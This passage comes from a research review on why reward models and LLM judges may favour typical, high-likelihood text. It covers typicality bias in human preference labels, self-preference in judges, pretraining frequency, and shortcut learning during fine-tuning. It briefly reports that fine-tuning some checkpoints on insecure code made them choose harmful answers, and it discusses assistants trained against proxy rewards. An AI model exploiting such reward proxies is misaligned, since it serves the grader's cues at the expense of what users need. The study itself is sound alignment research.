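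This result rules out the simplest likelihood explanation, that reward models prefer likely text whatever labels they are trained on, because such a preference would have kept the correlation positive. It is also weaker evidence against the idea that reward models learn to use perplexity as a cue. Many of the repurposed datasets are narrow, and in the sycophancy data the preferred responses often contain the same words. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model could have learned to reward those words and ignored perplexity.

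### Salience of common features

Finally, they suggest that features common in pretraining data are more salient, so fine-tuning tends to pick them up. For example, a reward model might learn to score helpfulness or agreeableness without representing perplexity. Because those features are common, responses that have them would also tend to be likely, and the reward model would agree with the baseline as a side effect.

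This explanation fits the results better than the alternatives do. The overlap can be large even where perplexity was a poor guide on the source, and training on labels that oppose perplexity can break the link without reversing it, because those labels may lead the model to some unrelated feature. Clymer and colleagues say they have only weak evidence for this explanation, which seems right, since they reached it mainly by eliminating the other two. They did not count how often any feature occurs in the corpus or measure how easily the model could use it, so their experiment cannot show whether "salient" means frequent or easy to extract.

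They also note that the differential elicitation scores of most tuning methods rise and fall together across the GENIES shifts, more closely than the raw accuracies do. They take this as a sign that the methods use similar representations that go beyond perplexity. I don't think much follows from it, because differential elicitation subtracts the same baseline accuracy from every method's score, which would make the results move together even if the methods had little in common.

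On the extreme shifts, larger reward models beat the perplexity baseline by a wider margin, but their mistakes also overlapped more with the baseline's. Higher accuracy alone would reduce the overlap. Two evaluators that each make independent errors on 40% of examples have an overlap of 25%, and at 30% the overlap is about 18%. So as the models improved, a larger share of their remaining errors matched the baseline's.

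That is hard to explain if likelihood is a noisy cue that better models learn to discount. A common cause explains it better, since a larger model may capture the regularities of its corpus more fully in both its predictions and its hidden states. But the evidence comes from only four models, all from 2023 and with at most 30 billion parameters.

### Likelihood in the preference labels

The people whose comparisons train commercial reward models may themselves prefer predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this *typicality bias* in *Verbalized Sampling*. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

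They model the reward behind a person's choice as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response, r_true the response's real usefulness, and π_ref(y | x) the probability a base model gives the response. The term ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. If α is above zero, people prefer the likelier of two equally useful responses.

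To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the difference in average log-probability per token predicted which response people rated as more helpful. It did. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

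Suppose two equally correct responses have perplexities of 4 and 8. Their average log-probabilities differ by log 2, or 0.69. Multiplying by 0.57 gives 0.40, whose sigmoid is about 0.60, so the likelier response would win about 60% of the time. In the HelpSteer pairs, moving from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above raised the chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. The effect also held across all 28,283 pairs after adjustment for correctness, with α between 0.46 and 0.49.

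An evaluator that accurately fits such labels would learn to favour likely text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve this bias. More data from the same raters would not remove it.

Reinforcement learning would then strengthen the effect in the assistant. Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy under their reward is proportional to

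π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. Take two equally good jokes, one of them three times as likely as the other under the base model. With γ = 2, the trained assistant would tell the likelier joke nine times as often. (The estimate of 0.57 can't simply go into this formula, because it comes from averages per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.)

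It is less certain that α measures a *bias*. Two responses can be equally correct and still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance. If the clearer response is also more likely, a rater who cares only about clarity will produce a positive α. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that likelihood predicts human ratings after accounting for correctness, but weaker evidence that people prefer typical text for its own sake.

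Likelihood is also a fairly weak cue in ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues tested five base models on four datasets and found that the models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figure, from 2,500 pairs of summaries, is barely distinguishable from chance. These rates are well below the 78% and 67% in the source datasets of Clymer and colleagues, where the worse responses were often deliberate failures written by ChatGPT. Scoring likelihood is therefore less useful to a reward model trained on real preferences than it was to theirs.

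### Judges that favour their own outputs

Developers also use language models as judges without fine-tuning them to score text. They put two responses in a prompt and ask which is better. Some judges favour their own responses, and several researchers have traced this to perplexity.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) measured self-preference bias using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight LLM judges.

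Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity between the two. Four of the six judges whose perplexities they could compute, including both Vicuna models, favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. So did later Llama models, up to Llama 3.1. When the perplexity gap was held constant, whether a judge had written the response itself made little difference for most judges. The researchers conclude that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text, which a model's own outputs usually are.

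One of Wataoka and colleagues' results complicates this conclusion. The judge oasst-pythia-12b favoured low-perplexity text more than people did and assigned lower perplexity to its own responses than to other models', yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. They could not include GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, in the perplexity analysis because its probabilities were unavailable. In the examples they examined, GPT-4 seemed to favour its own style, such as beginning a list of blue objects with a note that it could not see the user's surroundings.

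Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, also found that models prefer low-perplexity text when grading summaries. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same preference in models grading grammatical corrections and descriptions of structured data, and reduced it by including strongly affected cases as examples in the prompt. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured judges' preference for their own outputs against the verdicts of three other models and found that it also depended on response style and the judge's post-training data, so perplexity is probably only part of the explanation, even for judges.

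These findings don't transfer directly to reward models. A prompted judge gives its verdict through the same output layer it uses to predict text, typically as the probability of the token "A" or "B", and the direction it scores along wasn't learned from labelled examples of the task. A judge could therefore favour likely text for reasons that no longer apply once a new reward head replaces that layer. The results do make it more plausible that the model represents how familiar a text is, and that fine-tuning could pick up this information.

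### Evidence from fine-tuned scorers

Search systems are a closer comparison, since developers fine-tune pretrained models to score how relevant a document is to a query. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) reports that these models overrate low-perplexity documents. To test whether low perplexity causes the higher scores, its researchers used an instrumental-variable regression, which relies only on variation in perplexity that comes from an outside factor. They found that it does. They argue that the gradients for predicting text and for judging relevance are correlated, so training for relevance also makes the score respond to perplexity.

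This is the best causal evidence that a fine-tuned scorer can use likelihood itself. But it concerns relevance, and many search models score a document by comparing its vector with the query's, so they have no randomly initialized head whose direction must be learned from the labels. It is not yet known whether the same correlation arises when training a reward model.

Reward models don't reproduce their base models' probabilities. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares the tokens that reward models score highest with those that are most likely under Gemma models. Words such as "The" and "A" rank high on many of the likelihood lists, and "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" appear near the top for base models but not for the reward models. The comparison is informal, but its results would be surprising if reward scores mainly tracked likelihood.

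The base model does affect a reward model's rankings somewhat. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held even among reward models trained on the same preference data. A model usually assigns high probability to its own outputs, so a preference for likely text could explain this, but so could a shared style or opinions.

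Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated these possibilities a little further. They computed how likely 4,800 responses were under each of ten language models, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A positive result means the response is unusually likely under that model. Across five reward models, including some of the best available, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value.

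The reward models also did not consistently favour text typical of their own base models. For the four whose base models were among the ten, the correlations with their own base were 0.19, 0.11, 0.06 and −0.05. All five had their highest positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.18 to 0.37), although none was built on it. The reward model built on Qwen3-8B favoured text typical of Llama 3.1 (0.17) more than text typical of its own base (0.06). A simple preference for text to which the base model assigns high probability would not produce this pattern, but preference data that rewards a style resembling Qwen2.5's might.

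However, subtracting the median also removes the part of likelihood that all ten models share, which is the part most relevant to the idea of a typical internet author. A reward model could score generally predictable text much higher and still show weak correlations here. Comparing the same rewards with plain likelihood, on responses matched for quality, would test this directly.

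## How pretraining makes some features easier to use than others

For evaluators to pick up a feature because it was common in the pretraining corpus, frequent exposure must make the feature easier to use in the base model's hidden states, and fine-tuning must then favour features that are easy to use. Clymer and colleagues proposed a similar explanation but didn't measure either step. Other researchers have tested the first step, mostly for facts, toxicity and grammar.

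It is easy to confuse a corpus's size with how often a given feature occurs in it or the kind of text it contains. Doubling a corpus with more of the same text doubles the count of every feature but leaves each feature's share unchanged. Replacing half of an encyclopedia with an equal amount of film subtitles changes thousands of feature frequencies at once, even though the corpus stays the same size.

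### Facts that become linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when a model comes to represent a factual relation in a simple form. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a good model predicts "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the musician's name in a middle layer, and o the final hidden state. Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. For some relations, though, one matrix W and one vector b approximate the whole computation for nearly every subject:

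o ≈ W s + b

To estimate W, Merullo and colleagues took eight examples of a relation, measured how small changes in s alter o, and averaged the results. They then used W to edit the hidden state for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of edits that work is the relation's *causality* score, and they treated relations scoring above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

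They compared these scores with counts from the models' training data. The OLMo models' training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, so the researchers could search about two trillion tokens for about 10,000 names and count how often a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, they counted pairs that appeared in the same document.

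The more often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, the higher its causality score, with a correlation of 0.82. The score correlated less with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Relations were consistently linear once their subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Some relations became linear below these thresholds. The larger models seem to need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish that.

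This result separates the effect of frequency from that of the amount of pretraining unusually well. Relations with enough co-occurrences were already linear at the earliest OLMo checkpoints, while some rare ones were still not linear at the end of training. A model can also know a relation without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation 84% of the time when prompted with five examples, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. The stars and constellations in that relation had co-occurred about 21 times on average.

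Merullo and colleagues also fitted a regression (a random forest) that estimates how often a term occurred in the corpus from how linear its relation is. On relations left out of the fitting, its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. When fitted on OLMo-7B and applied to GPT-J, the regression was within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average.

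Some individual estimates were very poor. The estimate for "Princess Diana" was 4.6 times too low when the subject was Prince William and 207 times too low when it was Prince Harry. The regression's estimates of how often a subject and object occurred together were barely better than guessing the average.

A second regression predicted how common an answer was in the corpus from only the probability the model gave to the right answer and the model's accuracy on the prompt. Within OLMo-7B, it did little better than guessing the average. This is evidence for treating an answer's frequency in the corpus and its likelihood in context as separate.

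Merullo and colleagues did not train an evaluator, so their results do not show that a linear relation is more likely to influence a score. They also did not pretrain models on altered corpora, and they say that they cannot draw causal conclusions. Frequent relations may also be simpler or more regular, which could explain part of the correlation between frequency and linearity. For eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation fell to 0.42, perhaps because co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often a text expresses the idea. This problem would be worse for a persona, because no list of words would find every passage by a patient professional, whereas a search for two names finds most mentions of a fact.

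### Adding toxic text to a corpus

An experiment on toxicity gives better causal evidence. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive language. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from zero to 25%. The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' attention heads to detect toxic statements.

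Probes on the model trained with the most 4chan text were more accurate on average. The average gain was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points), but probes could also read toxicity especially well from more heads. Adding the forum text therefore made toxicity easier to extract. It also added slang, a new register and several billion extra tokens, so the frequency of toxicity may not explain the whole gain.

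Li and colleagues suggest a mechanism, which they tested in a tiny transformer. Its training data contained 12 features but its hidden state had only four dimensions, so the features' directions could not all be at right angles to each other. The researchers measured a feature's *entanglement* as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. This is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. When they added more data containing rare features, the entanglement of those features fell to about the average for the rest. If large models behave similarly, a reward head that scores a rare feature would tend to score some unrelated features too.

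How easily a model can use a feature depends on more than how often that feature appears in the pretraining data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the arrangement of some representations from how often words occur near each other, and finds the predicted arrangement in transformers. The arrangement persists even after large changes to those co-occurrences, because many words contribute to it. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports that co-occurrence counts explain early progress in linking words to things in a described scene, but not later progress. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), the frequencies of concepts and of pairs of concepts were only weakly related to whether a model combined them correctly in SCAN, an artificial language task.

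### Representing a feature and preferring it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested which of two features a model will use when both fit the labels, which none of the experiments above did. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, an encoder model similar to BERT, on Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose corpus they estimate at 30 billion words.

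They fine-tuned these models on 20 ambiguous classification tasks. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective, with one of five surface features, such as whether it is in title case. The following task pairs the form of the main verb with the presence of the word "the".

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
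| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

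Every sentence has one verb in the "-ing" form, so a classifier can't label sentences just by spotting that ending. It has to identify the main verb or rely on the word "the". Both rules fit the training labels perfectly, but on the test sentences the main-verb rule gets every label right and the "the" rule gets every label wrong.

The *linguistic bias score* is the Matthews correlation between a classifier's predictions and the test labels. It is 1 for a classifier that always follows the linguistic feature and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature. If the test set has equal numbers of each label and the errors are split evenly between them, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.6.

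Comparing preferences makes sense only if the model can represent both features. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned each model on nine control tasks, one for each feature, with no competing feature. Across all tasks, learning rates and amounts of disambiguating data, they fine-tuned each of the 13 models 267 times, for 3,471 runs in total.

Most models, even those pretrained on a million words, did almost perfectly on most controls. The main exceptions were the controls for two of the four linguistic features, on which models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly. But on the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained on up to a billion words tended to follow the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base showed a linguistic preference with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface feature. It usually relied on the main verb rather than "the", although "the" predicted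 the training labels perfectly.

More pretraining also made the smaller models easier to correct. The researchers replaced a few training sentences with disambiguating examples that supported the linguistic feature. The billion-word models began to switch to that feature when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set, and the 10-million- and 100-million-word models between 0.3% and 1%. The million-word models never fully switched.

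Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early in pretraining but come to prefer them much later. The delay is real, but their controls do not show that the representations had stopped improving. A control score near the maximum shows that a model can learn the feature when no other feature competes with it. The feature could still become easier to extract as pretraining continues, and other experiments have found that models are more likely to use features that are easier to extract. The late preference may therefore result from better representations.

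The billion-word figure is also rough. The only model trained on more text than that is RoBERTa-base, and its corpus includes news, web pages and stories as well as encyclopedia articles and books. The amount and the kind of text therefore both change at the point where the preference appears.

The results for title case do not fit a simple frequency explanation well. Irregular past-tense verbs such as "slept" must be far more common in novels and encyclopedia articles than whole sentences in title case. Yet when these two features competed, the billion-word models needed 100 disambiguating examples in 10,000 to follow the verb reliably, and RoBERTa-base needed 10. However, the models rarely relied on sentence length, another surface feature, even with little pretraining. Title case probably benefited more from being easy to detect from the characters than from its frequency in the corpus.

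### Changing the kind of text

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) varied both the kind and amount of pretraining text. They fine-tuned small pretrained transformers to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In every fine-tuning example, the main auxiliary was also the first one in the sentence, so the model could learn to move either. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "The dog that can swim has eaten." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Has the dog that can swim eaten?", while moving the first gives "Can the dog that swim has eaten?"

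A model pretrained on five million words of speech to children chose the main auxiliary 73% of the time. The same architecture managed 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia. With 100 million words, it reached 67% on general web text but only 27% on Wikipedia, which needed a billion words to get past 50%. The kind of text therefore mattered at least as much as the amount over much of this range. (The drop from 46% to 27% with more Wikipedia is odd. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be chance.)

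Mueller and Linzen then added the children's speech to the larger corpora. If the preference depended on how many simple sentences a model had seen, this should have strengthened it. Instead, the figure fell from 27% to 20% with Wikipedia and from 67% to 60% with web text, though they do not consider these changes significant. The same five million words that produced a strong preference alone had no clear effect as a small share of a corpus. This suggests that a feature's share of the corpus may matter as well as its count, or that a model learns different things from the same sentences when the rest of the corpus is different.

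The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain models on limited text, shows how much the training method matters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes its corpora of 10 million and 100 million words, more than half of which are transcribed or scripted speech. The entries were tested on the same kind of ambiguous tasks as RoBERTa. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) gives the official results, with bias scores multiplied by 100. An entry called ELC-BERT scored 47.2 with the larger corpus and 29.4 with the smaller, while BootBERT scored 27.7 and −9.7. More text strengthened the linguistic preference in both, but ELC-BERT already had a clear one with 10 million words, so the preference does not always require a billion.

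*Register Always Matters* (2025) also varies the kind of text, pretraining separate models on single web registers. But it measures benchmark scores, not which feature a model uses when several fit the data.

The frequency of a behaviour is easier to control in artificial data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretrained a small GPT-2 model on made-up sequences grouped into domains and tasks. Each task has two valid answers, such as the first or the last step of a sequence. They fine-tuned the model to give one answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other in a single domain and task. The second dataset is underspecified because it fits either a change in that domain and task alone or a wider one. On a hard task, the new answer spread further when it had made up a larger share of the pretraining data.

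This is the closest of these experiments to a test of whether frequency affects how a model generalises from underspecified labels. The studies varied and measured quite different things:

| Study | What differed in pretraining | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Frequency and amount, without altering the corpus | Linear representation of facts |
| Li and colleagues | Frequency of toxicity, along with the kind and amount of text | Accuracy of toxicity probes |
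| Warstadt and colleagues | Amount, plus the kind of text for RoBERTa-base | Feature preferred after fine-tuning |
| Mueller and Linzen | Kind and amount | Rule preferred after fine-tuning |
| Askin and colleagues | Frequency of one answer | Spread of that answer after fine-tuning |

Some researchers have also built classifiers on corpora with different political leanings, but none of the studies in the table varies how often a persona appears or trains a reward model.

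### Preferences without fine-tuning

A pretrained model can favour one feature over another before anyone fine-tunes it on a task. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 prompts containing 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. It then asked the model to label new texts for which the two features predicted different labels.

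In one task, the examples were pairs of sentences, and the labels could refer either to whether the second sentence followed from the first or to whether the pair came from a government document or fiction. The pretrained-only model, davinci, labelled new pairs by source 88% of the time. The instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did so 29% of the time and otherwise labelled them by the logical relation. On film and restaurant reviews, both models strongly favoured sentiment over features such as topic, length and punctuation. On toxic comments, neither model clearly favoured one feature.

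Davinci preferred source over logic, and the two sources, government prose and fiction, differ in register. A base model may have a strong tendency to sort texts by register before fine-tuning begins. But these are GPT-3 models from before 2023, and like the prompted judges, they had no reward head. The two models also differed in their pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole change. Si and colleagues did not vary the corpus and say they do not know how pretraining produces these preferences.

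### Preferences that come and go

A model's preferences can change sharply and then reverse during pretraining, although comparing a few corpus sizes suggests that they change steadily. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found these reversals in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* by testing many checkpoints of the OLMo3 and Apertus models. In one test, the prompt contained sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could either solve the next sum or continue the count. OLMo3-32B gave the right answer 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

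Similar swings occurred when the model had to choose between what is true and what merely sounds true, and when it had to connect separate biographical facts to one person. After 2 trillion tokens, OLMo3-32B could identify Hitler from scattered facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him still moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Ordinary benchmark scores stayed stable, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the swings.

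Neighbouring checkpoints had nearly the same amount of pretraining, and the kind of text hardly changed between them because the developers had shuffled the corpus. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which one the model uses. In a small test, they continued pretraining OLMo3-32B on text from stretches that had favoured either solving the sums or continuing the count. Text from each kind of stretch kept the model's behaviour steady in the expected direction, while randomly chosen text did not. Because they chose the text by its effect, the test does not show which property of the text was responsible.

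The swings also affected what the models learned from fine-tuning. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. If reward models behave the same way, two trained on identical labels could learn different features only because they started from different checkpoints of one pretraining run.

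## How fine-tuning chooses among features that fit the labels

Pretraining may make politeness much easier for a model to use than correctness, or the reverse. When the labels fit both, which one the model learns to score depends on how gradient training uses features that differ in this way.

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple predictive features first, and sometimes only those. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) compared neural networks, as they trained, with linear classifiers for the same tasks. In one task, the network had to separate five classes of picture from five others. By the end of the network's first phase of training, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of what the network had learned about the labels. A random classifier that was equally informative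 about the labels accounted for 31%. The networks later learned more complicated distinctions but kept the linear part.

This bias can make a network ignore every feature but the simplest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built examples with 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. A single cut along the first coordinate separated the two classes, while each of the others required four cuts because the classes alternated in five bands. When the researchers shuffled the first coordinate's values across the examples after training, which broke its link with the label, the network's accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling the other 49 made no difference. Networks relied on the first coordinate alone even when added noise limited its accuracy to 95%.

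All these networks started from random weights, so "simple" meant simple in terms of pixels or raw numbers. Pretraining can change which features are simple, because an evaluator starts from a base model that already converts text into hidden states. For example, it takes an elaborate computation to determine from a comment's words whether it is toxic, but a single direction in the hidden state may already encode the answer.

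### Gradient starvation

A feature that already fits the labels can stop the model from learning other features. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state encodes politeness and another encodes correctness in the company's dataset of polite correct answers and rude incorrect ones. The preferred answer is always 3 units higher on politeness and 1 unit higher on correctness. A linear reward head starts with both weights at zero. Each training step raises each weight in proportion to that feature's difference, multiplied by one minus the probability the model assigns to the preferred answer.

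The weight on politeness grows three times as fast as the weight on correctness. The two answers also differ three times as much in politeness as in correctness, so politeness adds to the score difference nine times as fast. When the score difference reaches 4, politeness contributes 3.6 and correctness 0.4. The probability of the preferred answer is now 0.98, and both weights almost stop changing. If correctness had been the only useful feature, its weight would have kept growing until it contributed all 4 points. On a new pair with a rude correct answer and a polite incorrect one, the incorrect answer scores 3.2 points higher, and the correct one gets a probability of 0.04.

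*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for a case in which a feature present in most examples of a class slows the learning of a rarer one. (Frequency here means frequency in the labelled data, which is a separate matter from frequency in the pretraining corpus.) *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Each feature i has a strength s_i, and z_j is the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

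dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

so that making feature i stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature j. The paper proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength, under the standard classification loss and an approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights.

In the paper's simplest experiment, a small change in the data changed which features the network used. The network had 500 hidden units and had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it used both axes and learned a curved boundary. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, it used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

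*Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores. The penalty keeps the response to the dominant feature small, so the responses to the other features can grow. In the experiment with the points, the network learned the curved boundary again with the penalty.

### Predictivity and availability

*Gradient Starvation* defines a feature's strength in a way that mixes two properties. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates them into *predictivity*, which is how often the feature agrees with the label, and *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

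They generated data in which they could set each property independently. For every example, they drew a label of +1 or −1 and two correlated numbers, z_c for the intended ("core") feature and z_s for the competing ("shortcut") feature. The sign of z_c matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the figure for z_s. They then placed the two numbers in a 100-dimensional input:

x = α_c w_c z_c + α_s w_s z_s

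where w_c and w_s are random directions and α_c and α_s are amplifications. Raising α_s makes the competing feature larger in the input without making it any more informative. The researchers could also reduce a feature's availability by *nesting* it, which means passing it through layers of a random network that a classifier then has to undo.

Since both features carry information, a statistically optimal classifier would use both to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined *shortcut bias* as how much more a network relies on the competing feature than the optimal classifier does. They measured it on 900 test points covering every combination of the two features.

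When the features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. Amplifying the competing feature enough made networks favour it even when it was less predictive than the intended one. This bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with a nonlinear step between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Nesting the intended feature more deeply than the competing one also increased the bias.

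The results carried over to images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, and a standard image network relied too much on whichever shape was larger. They also trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them more accurate on birds shown against the other type's background.

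Hermann and colleagues derived how a feature's predictivity and amplification trade off in very wide two-layer ReLU networks. The network leans towards the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network would therefore lean towards the less predictive feature once its amplification was more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation needs several approximations, and it predicts only which feature the network leans towards, not how strongly. In their experiments on network depth, they used an amplification ratio of 64.

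They also prove that linear networks have no availability bias. This is compatible with the politeness example because they define bias as how far the pattern of predictions changes when they rescale a feature. In their approximation, a linear network has only one possible pattern, so rescaling can't change it. The same formula still weights each underlying feature by the square of its amplification, as in that example.

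Their linear networks were nearly unbiased in practice too, probably because the two features disagreed on many training examples. That disagreement gives a linear network a single best weighting, and amplifying a feature 64 times only makes its best weight 64 times smaller. When labels are fully underspecified, there is no single best weighting, so this result does not extend to that case.

### The kernel account

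A training step on one example also changes a network's output on others. If two polite answers have similar hidden states, a step that raises the score of one will raise the score of the other. The *neural tangent kernel* measures, for every pair of examples, how strongly a step on one changes the output on the other. When many examples share a feature, their training steps push the network in the same direction, so it learns the feature quickly.

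Mathematically, one can split the kernel into patterns across the dataset, called eigenvectors (or eigenfunctions, for a continuous distribution of data), each with an eigenvalue λ. With squared-error loss, the gap between outputs and labels along a pattern shrinks over time t as

e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. Take two patterns with eigenvalues of 10 and 1. When only 1% of the gap remains along the fast pattern, 63% still remains along the slow one.

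*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyzes this for linear networks trained on clustered data. In the bird photographs, for example, waterbirds over water form a large cluster and waterbirds over land a small one. The paper shows that directions pointing to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network first learns the competing feature that defines those clusters.

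Being learned first need not matter if the network catches up later. Lim and colleagues therefore also calculated each direction's weight after training has converged. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the weight for a cluster containing a share π of the data has size

π / (V + π)

where V is the average variance within clusters. Take shares of 0.9 and 0.1. With a variance of 1, the large cluster's weight is 0.47 and the small one's is 0.09, about five times less. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. So the competing feature keeps its lead after training only if the examples within a cluster vary a good deal. Lim and colleagues point out that Hermann and colleagues' proof assumed very small variance, and they argue that this is unrealistic for real data.

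The same analysis shows a limit of spectral decoupling. As the penalty on output scores gets stronger, the linear network's solution approaches the one it would reach with squared-error loss, which can still favour the competing feature.

To test the account on a more complex network, Lim and colleagues measured how closely a set of labels lined up with the kernel's fast patterns. In a pretrained image network, labels based on the shortcut lined up better than the true labels for images of both birds and faces. However, they chose the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. They avoided that problem in a test with handwritten digits by adding a patch that predicted the label. The patch lined up better with the fast patterns as they enlarged it from one pixel to 7 by 7.

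The kernel account assumes an extremely wide network whose internal features hardly change during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a similar result without that assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their two-layer network has to learn whether two input values differ, which no linear rule can capture, while a third value, the shortcut, nearly always matches the label. The network learns the shortcut exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples by a wide margin, learning slows and the intended feature stays suppressed, even with enough data to learn that feature on its own. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the rest.

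This proof requires the share of disambiguating examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the intended feature but doesn't forget the other one.

### Measuring extractability before fine-tuning

Most of this theory concerns networks trained from scratch. For a pretrained language model, the hidden states take the place of the raw input, and extractability takes the place of availability. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether extractability predicts which feature a fine-tuned classifier will use.

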